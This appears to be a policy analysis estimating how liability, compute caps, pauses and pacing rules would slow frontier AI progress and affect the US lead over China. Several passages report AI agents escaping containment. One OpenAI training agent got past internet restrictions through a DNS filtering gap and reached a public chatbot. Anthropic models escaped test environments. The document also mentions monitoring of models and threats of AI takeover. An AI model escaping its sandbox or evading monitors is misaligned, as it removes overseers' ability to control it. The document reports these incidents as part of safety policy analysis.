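Trout himself doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence discourage caution more than the limits on what a company can pay do. If he is right, liability alone would slow developers very little and make them only slightly safer, and insurance would have to work mainly through the insurer's inspections and conditions.

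Strict liability would also burden American developers more than Chinese ones. An American victim could sue a Chinese company but might never collect damages. Requiring every developer that sells in the United States to carry insurance would reduce this imbalance, though it couldn't stop people from downloading open-weight models.

The greatest risk to speed is that no insurer will offer the required cover. Developers would then have to stop, even without a vote in Congress for a pause. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents. This would keep developers working, but if the protection were free, taxpayers would bear the largest risks. Trout has suggested that the government charge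 developers for such cover according to how risky they are.

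## Limits on computing power

Developers need chips to train models and test new methods, so a rule that takes chips away slows research directly. The term "compute limits" covers four different rules, one of which doesn't actually limit anything.

A reporting threshold imposes duties on the developer of any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations, such as the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. A developer may use ten times that many if it publishes its safety framework and reports incidents. The threshold could slow research only if developers kept their training runs just below it, as some French firms seem to have stopped growing just short of 50 employees. Frontier developers have little reason to do that, because the paperwork delays their progress by only minutes.

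A cap on training runs forbids any single run above a set size. It slows progress because larger runs have been a main source of better models, but developers can still use the rest of their chips as they like.

A cap on research compute limits the total computing power a developer can use for experiments and training, but not for serving customers. It slows both the search for better methods and the growth of models, and a developer can't avoid it by splitting one large training run into several small ones.

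A limit on growth lets developers keep the chips they have but slows how quickly they can add more, for example by restricting the construction of data centres. It has no effect on AI progress on the first day, but slows it more every month after that.

### What a cap on training runs leaves open

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the computing used to train GPT-5 is about 66 times the treaty's limit.

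A fixed cap weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, developers limited to 10²⁴ operations could match GPT-5 after:

ln 66 / ln 3 ≈ 3.8 years

Methods may now be improving faster than that. Cotra infers that they arrive two to three times as fast at Anthropic. If that were true everywhere, and the loss of large runs didn't change it, the wait would be only 15 to 23 months. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, a gain that would ordinarily take roughly two years.

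A cap on training also leaves developers free to spend more on running their models, either by having a model reason longer about each problem or by running thousands of copies. Much of the recent gain on Epoch AI's index came from models that reason at length. However, teaching a model to reason well takes additional training, which a cap can count. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan depends on large training runs remaining necessary, and they see early signs that this may be changing.

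A third way around the cap is to do many smaller training runs. A developer could train a dozen specialised models, each just under the limit, or keep adding training to an existing one. The draft treaty therefore sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download the weights of many of them.

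Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If better methods contribute another factor of three each year, a rough calculation suggests that freezing the size of training runs would slow progress, measured in logarithms, to a little under half its former speed. This assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate.

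### Whether better methods need more chips

With less computing power, methods might improve more slowly, because researchers find them by running experiments. The defence think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the country with the most computing power can run more of the experiments that lead to efficient models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that American companies can try more approaches than Chinese ones. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source measures how much research slows when a developer loses chips.

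The usual counterexample is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed influential methods with far fewer chips than its American rivals had. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that such methods narrow the gap only if they help developers with few chips more than developers with many. A method that helps both equally leaves a tenfold gap in computing power unchanged.

The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came mostly from AI labour, which suggests that chips were not the tightest constraint. But the AI systems that do this research also run on chips. If a cap covered only the computing power used for experiments and training, a developer could partly make up for it with more AI labour. A cap that also covered the models doing research inside the company would reduce both experiments and AI labour.

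### From computing power to speed

The estimates by Parrack put a number on the relationship: 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If speed rises with computing power raised to some exponent ε, this implies:

ε = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

An exponent of one half is the square-root rule from earlier. The table applies it to a cap that binds only the American lab.

| Research compute the American lab keeps | Speed compared with no cap | Speed compared with its Chinese counterpart | Progress lost per year |
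|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.9 times | none |
| 75% | 87% | 1.6 times | 1.6 months |
| 50% | 71% | 1.3 times | 3.5 months |
| 29% | 53% | equal | 5.6 months |
| 15% | 39% | 0.7 times | 7.4 months |

An American lab that gave up half its research compute would therefore run at about 70 percent of its former speed and still outpace its Chinese counterpart. The exponent is uncertain. If it were 0.3, the American lab would keep 81 percent of its speed and work 1.2 times as fast as the Chinese one. If speed rose in proportion to research compute, the American lab would keep half its speed and work 1.75 times as fast as the Chinese one. Whatever the exponent, the two labs would work at the same speed if the American lab kept 29 percent of its research compute, because they would then have equal amounts of computing power.

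The table assumes that both labs have equally capable models and put the same share of their chips into research, that the Chinese lab runs at full speed, and that neither lab learns from the other. In reality, the American lab has better models to help with its research, and the Chinese lab can copy from the American one.

Parrack adds that slower research would free chips for other work. He estimates that if China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over for running models. This follows from his 9 to 1 ratio of American to Chinese computing power, since (9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17. The calculation assumes that all the American labs together match the Chinese total. If four labs each matched it, the ratio would be 14.

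Parrack raises three objections to his own argument: China might pool its labs' chips, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling and failed export controls would both reduce the 3.5-to-1 ratio. If a pooled Chinese project had twice the computing power of today's leading Chinese lab, the American lab could give up only 43 percent of its research compute before the two were equal, and halving it would leave the lab slightly slower than the project. If the project had 3.5 times as much, any cap would put the American lab behind.

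American officials would have to set the cap using estimates of how many chips Chinese labs have. An error could accidentally give up the American lead, which is a reason to keep the cap well above the parity point. If the true ratio of American to Chinese computing power were 2.5 to 1, parity would come at 40 percent instead of 29.

### How growing computing power softens a cap

A cap set as a share of a developer's chips allows the use of more chips as the developer buys more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this effect for a single developer. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, with half the developer's chips on research. Computing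 power doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every 12 months under the square-root rule.

If a cap halves the share of chips that go to research, the developer must do the same total amount of research at 71 percent of the capacity it would otherwise have had on any given date. It finishes at time t, in months, where:

2^(t/12) = 1 + √2 × (2^(18/12) − 1), so t ≈ 22.1

The cap delays the developer by 4.1 months. If computing power did not grow, the delay would be 7.5 months, because the developer would not have more chips by the time it reached the later stages. The same equation can be used to estimate the effect of limiting that growth.

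| Rule | Length of the takeoff period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 months | none |
| Research share halved | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| Growth slowed, so that computing power doubles every 12 months | 22.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Computing power frozen at its starting level | 31.7 months | 13.7 months |

A freeze on growth doesn't reduce computing power at first, but it eventually causes more than three times the delay of halving the research share. The exact delays depend on the assumed 18-month period and six-month doubling time. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of AI development.

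The paper's main question is whether customers or capabilities research should give up chips for safety research. If customers do, every new capability still arrives on time. In the model, extra safety work early in the period lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 51 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received. If capabilities research gives up the chips instead, each percentage point of reduction in that chance delays it by about three days. A law requiring a minimum share of chips for safety research could therefore leave the pace of frontier AI progress almost unchanged, provided that the developer could bear the lost revenue.

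Whether taking chips from research or from customers slows progress less depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. Gan finds that the chips should come from research if the exponent is below 0.31 or if research takes more than 64 percent of the developer's computing power, and from customers if the exponent is above 0.85. The model assumes that officials can tell safety research from other research, which is difficult in practice.

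### A 15 percent cap and how to check it

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a paper for the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on research compute. From January 2027, a developer could put no more than 15 percent of its computing power into making models more capable. In their illustrative example, an uncapped developer uses 66 percent this way. They roughly estimate that the cap would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of AI progress driven by AI itself. They consider a year too short to prevent a takeover by AI, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

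If the takeoff period would otherwise last 18 months, Gan's equation gives a delay of about nine months for a cut from 66 to 15 percent. This is only weak confirmation, because the 18-month figure itself came from the AI Futures Project.

By Parrack's figures, the United States would lose its speed advantage if it adopted this cap alone. A developer that cut research from 66 to 15 percent of its compute would keep 23 percent of its research compute and work at about 90 percent of the speed of its Chinese counterpart. A cap of 20 percent would leave the two roughly level.

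Enforcing such a cap requires a reliable account of how a company uses its chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on research needs such an account, even if the restriction doesn't mention computing power, because a company could break the rule on chips that nobody monitors. The proposal therefore starts with disclosure. The company logs every job on its chips and sorts the jobs by purpose, and an outside auditor checks the result. Disclosure doesn't limit research by itself.

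A longer version of the proposal, by Dean and Larsen (2026), also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggests publishing the figures every two weeks. Dean and Larsen especially worry that companies could use outside computing power or pass off capability research as something else. With stricter auditing, they think the error could stay at about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a developer with a 15 percent cap could use 21 percent and would work about 18 percent faster than intended.

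### Why companies keep racing

Companies could limit their own research compute without a law. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) explains why they might not. In its model, three identical labs each decide what share of their chips to use for research. A lab that finishes the takeoff period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

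Each lab takes account of only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. It accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative danger by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers earlier profits. κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3 percent. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, no lab could gain on the others, and a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough.

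The White House Accord, with its controls and audits, leaves every lab free to choose its research share. It changes none of the terms in the formula, so the labs in the model still put half their chips into research. If one lab alone adopted the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry would get only 27 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk.

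The result about the Accord follows almost directly from the set-up, and the model's numbers depend heavily on its assumptions. Gan chose the value of κ that makes the labs race at 50 percent, so the model is not independent evidence that competition is this strong. No value of κ would make them race at 50 percent if the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent. The labs in the model also ignore revenue from customers. If safety work had to take up 25 percent of their chips, they would put the remaining 75 percent into research and serve no customers, which no real company would do.

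The common rule would also slow a country with a foreign competitor far too much. It would cut research's share of computing power to 0.06 percent and lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 69.

### Copying and the size of the lead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign competitor that starts six months behind the leader. The competitor advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 11 percent of the gap in capability each month. Under the 0.06 percent rule, the leader would lose its lead after about 14 months.

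In the main scenario, the leader can still slow down by cutting research from 50 percent of its computing power to 0.85 percent, and stay just ahead until it finishes. Under Parrack's parity point, it could cut research only to 14 percent of its computing power, which is 29 percent of the original research compute.

The two results differ because of how fast the follower can work without copying. Gan took from the AI Futures Project the judgement that a follower six months behind would need a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. For that to be true, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress must come from copying, and at equal capability its own research must run at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Parrack's ratio implies 53 percent. In Gan's model, the smallest research share that keeps the lead is:

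50% × (follower's own research speed / leader's full speed)²

This gives 0.85 percent for a speed of 13 percent, and 14 percent for a speed of 53 percent, which matches Parrack's parity point. The higher figure is safer to use, because a speed of 13 percent would mean that the follower's research was worth what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its chips, and leading Chinese labs have far more chips than that.

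Staying ahead is also different from keeping the whole lead. In a simplified version of the model with constant speeds, the gap in capability settles at:

gap = (leader's speed − follower's own research speed) / δ

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. Suppose the lead is steady at six months and the American lab then halves its research compute. If 81 percent of Chinese progress comes from copying, the lead shrinks to about 5.4 months. If Chinese labs can do 53 percent of the work themselves, it shrinks to about three. Halving research compute would shorten the American lead by between half a month and three months, and the lead would then stabilize at the new level instead of shrinking indefinitely.

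The loss is limited because a slower leader gives the follower less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also counts this as an advantage of slowing American companies first.

### One ceiling for both countries

A common ceiling on training runs would constrain the United States first, because its runs are larger. A ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, for example, would immediately rule out another run the size of GPT-5's. It would still allow one the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's, which took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, and Chinese developers could more than double the size of their runs before they reached the limit. If their runs grew fourfold a year, that would take seven or eight months. After that, American companies could no longer use their extra chips for larger training runs than those of their Chinese rivals.

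The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is low enough to bind both countries at once. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as many operations to train. The United States would still give up more, because GPT-5 used about 66 times the ceiling and China's Kimi K2 Thinking about four times. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" but consider that better than a race.

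A common cap on the share of chips that go to research would instead slow both countries by the same proportion. If developers in both halved their research compute, all of them would slow to about 70 percent of their former speed, and the American lab would still work 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. The United States would therefore prefer a percentage cap, while China would prefer an absolute ceiling. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, a percentage cap would be hard to negotiate.

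The draft treaty also bans research that would make general AI models more capable, so that better methods can't be used to get around the ceiling. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. A run of 10²² operations takes about a week on 16 H100s, so reaching 10²⁴ on an unmonitored group of that size would take about two years.

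With all these parts in place, the treaty would halt frontier development in both countries, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this doesn't exist yet. The delay would be far longer than under any cap in this section, but it would apply to China too.

An agreement that allows both countries to keep adding chips becomes harder to maintain over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries stop making their models more capable while their computing power keeps growing. If the follower secretly resumed research at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but if it resumed after two years, it would need less than six. Inspectors would therefore have to find violations faster and faster, at a rising cost. On Gan's numbers, the agreement stops being worth the cost to both countries once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months,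 which happens after almost 19 months.

That date is illustrative, because Gan had no evidence for how much either country values cooperation or how much inspections cost. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. A follower that copies less is also harder to deter. If its own research ran at 53 percent of the leader's speed, as Parrack's ratio implies, the agreement would last at most two and a half months at the original inspection cost. The growth of computing power matters almost as much. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement in the main scenario would last about 11 months instead of 19. A treaty that also slowed the growth of both countries' chip stocks should therefore last longer.

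## Pauses and agreed slower development

A pause stops some or all AI work for a time, whereas a cap on research compute only slows it. How much a pause delays frontier AI progress depends on which work stops, who stops and what has to happen before work resumes.

A developer can stop releasing models, stop one training run, or stop all research that makes models more capable. Stopping releases, like a slow pre-release test, mainly costs the developer revenue. Stopping a training run leaves researchers free to look for better methods, so progress halts only if all capabilities research stops. If a single company stops, its rivals carry on, including Chinese companies if every American company stops. If both countries stop and each can check on the other, the gap between them stays roughly the same.

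Some pauses end after a set time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause.

Other pauses end when developers have dealt with a danger. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer stop certain research whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear of the result and also stop related work until they had studied the danger and taken precautions.

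Anthropic's main condition for a pause concerns how it starts. In June 2026, the company supported a pause only if several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). It said a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else, in a passage quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's September essay of the same name.

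### Catching up after a pause

A six-month pause can set a developer back by less than six months. During the pause, chips ordered earlier still arrive, builders finish data centres, and researchers collect ideas to try later. The developer then resumes work with more computing power and more ideas than it had when it stopped.

Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff period, with research capacity doubling every 12 months, gives a rough idea of the effect. If all research stops for the first six months while chips keep arriving, the developer finishes after t months, where:

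2^(t/12) = 2^(6/12) + 2^(18/12) − 1, so t ≈ 20.4

The six-month pause delays the developer by only 2.4 months, because the developer loses the months when it has the fewest chips. A pause in months 12 to 18 would cause a delay of 4.4 months. If the supply of chips froze along with the research, the delay would be the full six months.

The calculation leaves out AI's contribution to research. Chips pile up during a pause, but the models that help with research don't improve. The more progress depends on AI systems improving their successors, the closer the delay comes to the length of the pause.

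A pause in only one stage of development can slow progress far less. Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the large initial run on text and other data) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, while its other research continues (Parekh 2026, *AI*). The AI Futures Project modelled the effect and estimated a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even a delay five times as long would be about two weeks.

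A pause can also delay progress by more than its own length. Researchers may leave for a company that hasn't paused, and engineers need time to restart a training run across thousands of chips. If the developer has to abandon the run, it loses the work already done too. No frontier developer is known to have stopped all its research for months, so the size of these losses is largely guesswork.

### OpenAI's two pauses

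On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

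OpenAI's two-week pause covered the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon but said the pause would affect later ones. The largest run was therefore delayed by more than two weeks, and OpenAI's research as a whole by less.

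The second pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped letting them use tools. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. The pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The agent had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

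The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI decided not to restart the run in which the agent had escaped. It planned a new run with more training against such behaviour, so it lost any progress from the old run as well as the 12 days. It also rebuilt its training environments to work offline and had its strongest models look for ways to escape them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists some of the models' findings, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

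METR's recent doubling time of about 110 days gives a ceiling on what a pause costs in capability, if the developer loses the whole period and no earlier work:

- For 12 days, 2^(12/110) ≈ 1.08, so without the pause the time horizon would be about 8 percent longer.
- For six months, 2^(182/110) ≈ 3.1, so it would be about three times as long.

With METR's older doubling times of 131 and 196 days, the six-month figure falls to 2.6 and 1.9.

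These figures apply to the developer that pauses. The country can lose less, or nothing, because Anthropic, Google and xAI could continue while OpenAI paused. Three days before the September incident, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race.

Rivals can do less to keep a country's AI progress going when the same problem affects them all. Anthropic's models had also escaped from outside test environments. Beijing Business Today reports that the company responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, freezing some of its reinforcement-learning environments and pausing non-essential training. Neither company stopped altogether, but both had reason to slow down for part of the year.

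OpenAI's new safeguards may slow its research more than its two pauses did, which together lasted 26 days. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models in training, and it estimated that this takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If all its research compute needed that much extra computing power, the square-root rule would imply research about 9 percent slower, a loss of around 32 days a year. If half did, the loss would be about 17 days. The slowdown will probably shrink as OpenAI makes the monitoring more efficient, but it recurs every year.

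Liu also reports that some readers suspect laboratories might cite safety to excuse a training run that was going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell when this happens. If the suspended runs were already going badly, the pauses slowed OpenAI less than their length suggests.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei had little sympathy for the 2023 letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers at the time would not have known what to do with the extra time, because their models were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act coherently in the world. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Developers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

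He changed his mind about slowing down because AI progress has accelerated since the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's help in building AI, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His September plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Training would continue throughout. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a safety advocate who likens a pause to braking a car, and pacing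 to not bolting a rocket engine onto the back.

Amodei accepts much of the China argument. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that he wrote that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. But a lead of four to nine months is too short for the slowdown of a year or two that he would like. He therefore needs a longer lead or slower AI progress in China, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. Mowshowitz names three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

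Bauschard argues that a slightly better model doesn't by itself bring military dominance, because an army of AI-driven drones also takes minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. This weakens the claim that losing a few months at the frontier would be a disaster. The argument applies less to a lead of several years, or to AI that could design the drones and run the factories.

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed this.

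He instead proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants to prevent "full" self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and the successor builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He does not object to AI companies using models for tasks such as writing code to filter training data, which they have long done. Under his proposed law, a developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

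Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using a new model for research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may get longer. During the wait, the company can use the new model for other work, and its researchers can still use the previous one.

A wait of this kind causes a delay that grows as AI improves. Suppose research speed is proportional to the capability of the models doing the research, and every improvement has to wait L days. By the time research is G times as fast as at the start, the developer is behind by roughly:

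delay ≈ L × ln G

A 14-day wait would cause a delay of about 10 days by the time research speed had doubled, and about 32 days by the time it had risen tenfold. The formula behind these estimates works only while the wait is much shorter than the time research speed takes to double.

Lifland reports median delays from a much more detailed model, assuming that the wait applies throughout the takeoff. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

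| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that these medians are highly uncertain, but they still show that the legal version would slow progress substantially. A two-month delay equals between a quarter and a half of the mid-2026 lead, and a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could erase a four-month lead. If the law bound only American companies, the China argument would be a serious objection to it.

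The voluntary version is too short for that. Häggström, who wants developers to stop altogether, calls it hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 84 days. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, though share prices move for many reasons.

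Amodei would also let the government block the training or internal use of models that pass certain capability thresholds before safety has caught up. Such a block would be a pause with no fixed end. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but he expects disputes over each judgement and thinks caps on research compute are a better way to control the pace.

### A pause first, then a deal with China

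The AI Futures Project wants to begin with the pause that Amodei rejects. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States probably needs China's cooperation. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to hold China back.

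Amodei and Lifland differ less about China than they seem to. Amodei's year or two is also longer than the lead, so his plan too depends on somehow restraining China. They disagree mainly about how long safety research needs, and neither has strong evidence. Amodei's optimism suits a company that sells frontier models, and Lifland's estimate would justify a pause of almost any length.

A second disagreement is about how a pause would affect the negotiations. Stopping first is a convincing signal because the side that stops gives something up. But if Chinese companies carried on, every month of talks would shrink the lead, giving Chinese negotiators a reason to take their time. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, regards halting and then resuming in a worse position as a blunder.

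The damage might be reversible. Suppose that a six-month pause wiped out a six-month lead. If the leading American developer then worked 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, as Parrack estimates, it would be six months of Chinese progress ahead again after:

6 / (1.9 − 1) ≈ 6.7 months

Copying would lengthen the recovery, which would fail if the United States had lost its advantage in chips. The country would also have a smaller lead for more than half a year. People who expect AI to decide a military contest within that time will find this unacceptable, but those who expect its effects to spread over many years may not.

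Setting a maximum length for the pause would limit how much of its lead the United States could lose. If American companies stopped for 60 days and resumed unless China had joined them, a four-month lead would shrink to two months at worst. But China could wait out the 60 days, so a short pause is also a weaker signal.

Leicht prefers pacing, but complains that nobody has settled what it means or how to enforce it. Opponents can therefore attack a version that no supporter wants, while supporters can claim benefits that their own version wouldn't bring. Anthropic's 14-day wait and the AI Futures Project's 15 percent cap are both called pacing, yet the project estimates that the wait would delay progress by a few weeks and the cap by about a year.

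### Whether companies can slow down by themselves

One objection to all these proposals is that companies that want to slow down can do so without a law. This fits David Sacks's view of the White House Accord as companies accepting responsibility. The objection has some force, since OpenAI paused twice without being ordered to and Anthropic chose its own waiting period.

Anthropic's choice also shows the limits of that freedom. Amodei thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days is right when the law binds every American developer, but his company waits only 14 days when it acts alone. This difference is what one would expect if each company feared that the others would use the time to overtake it, though competition may not explain all of it, since Anthropic calls the short wait a first step. Karpf doubts that an industry competing for market share and investors' money can police itself at all, and he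 would give Amodei less power over the question.

Companies could avoid this problem by slowing down together, but competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they develop products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination will therefore need government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for both collective action by companies and government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring. It says concrete proposals on pacing will follow.

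The government could limit its role to permitting a narrow agreement among companies, such as a common waiting period, without forcing any of them to join. An official who believes companies should be free to slow down has little reason to refuse. The agreement would still slow the whole country's AI progress, and a company that stayed out could take the lead. Members would probably consider both Chinese developers and domestic companies outside the agreement when setting the length of the wait.

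### Whether haste causes setbacks

Parrack argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all, because rushing causes setbacks that may lose a developer more time than it gained. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". As evidence, Parrack says OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

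How much slowing this would justify depends on the time lost. Suppose that setbacks cost a developer H days a year and that pacing would prevent all of them. Pacing then pays for itself if it slows research by no more than:

s = H / 365

If OpenAI lost 26 days a year to pauses like those of August and September, and pacing prevented all of them, a 7 percent slowdown would break even. If pacing prevented only half the loss, the break-even slowdown would be just under 4 percent. Adding two full months for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra raises the loss to 86 days and the break-even slowdown to 24 percent, but this overstates the loss, because research continued while customers waited.

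Under the square-root rule, halving research compute slows research by about 29 percent, so pacing that halves compute would have to prevent about 107 lost days a year to make up for the delay. Pacing can therefore make up for its own delay if it is mild, such as a short waiting period, but not if it requires the deep cuts that the AI Futures Project wants. A discarded training run could add weeks to the time lost without pacing, but much of OpenAI's other research continued during its August and September pauses.

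It is also unclear whether haste caused the setbacks. The September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced that it was slowing down and tightening its safeguards. The gap in its DNS filtering would have existed at any speed, and a slower schedule helps only if staff use the time to look for such gaps. Anthropic also fits Parrack's argument poorly, since it had escapes of its own, yet METR estimates that it doubled its rate of progress. The two companies differ in models, staff and luck, so comparing them can't settle the question.

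The argument is stronger for rarer and larger losses. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents, and a worse accident could lead the government to halt development at every American company. If pacing lowered the yearly chance of a six-month national halt by five percentage points, it would save an average of nine days a year. Parrack points out that frontier companies are not on course to protect their models from a hostile state, and that slower development would give them time to improve their security. If those improvements lowered the yearly chance of losing a six-month lead to theft by ten percentage points, they would save another 18 days a year. Both probabilities are illustrative, but the 27 days saved would offset a slowdown of about 7 percent, even if pacing prevented none of the setbacks that OpenAI has had so far.

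## How China's own rules and its reliance on US advances change the cost of a US delay

Chinese developers may not keep up their pace during an American delay, because China has its own AI rules and some Chinese progress comes from copying American work. Comparing the length of the delay with the American lead could therefore overstate how much of the lead would be lost.

For each day that China's own rules delay its AI research, an American delay reduces the US lead by one day less. If an American rule delays US research by 30 days and a Chinese rule delays Chinese research by 20, the United States loses 10 days of its lead.

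### A three-month halt in three cases

Suppose that the lead is steady at six months and that every American developer stops research for three months.

If Chinese developers don't rely on US advances, they gain three months on US developers. The US lead falls to three months and stays there, provided that both countries then advance at the same pace.

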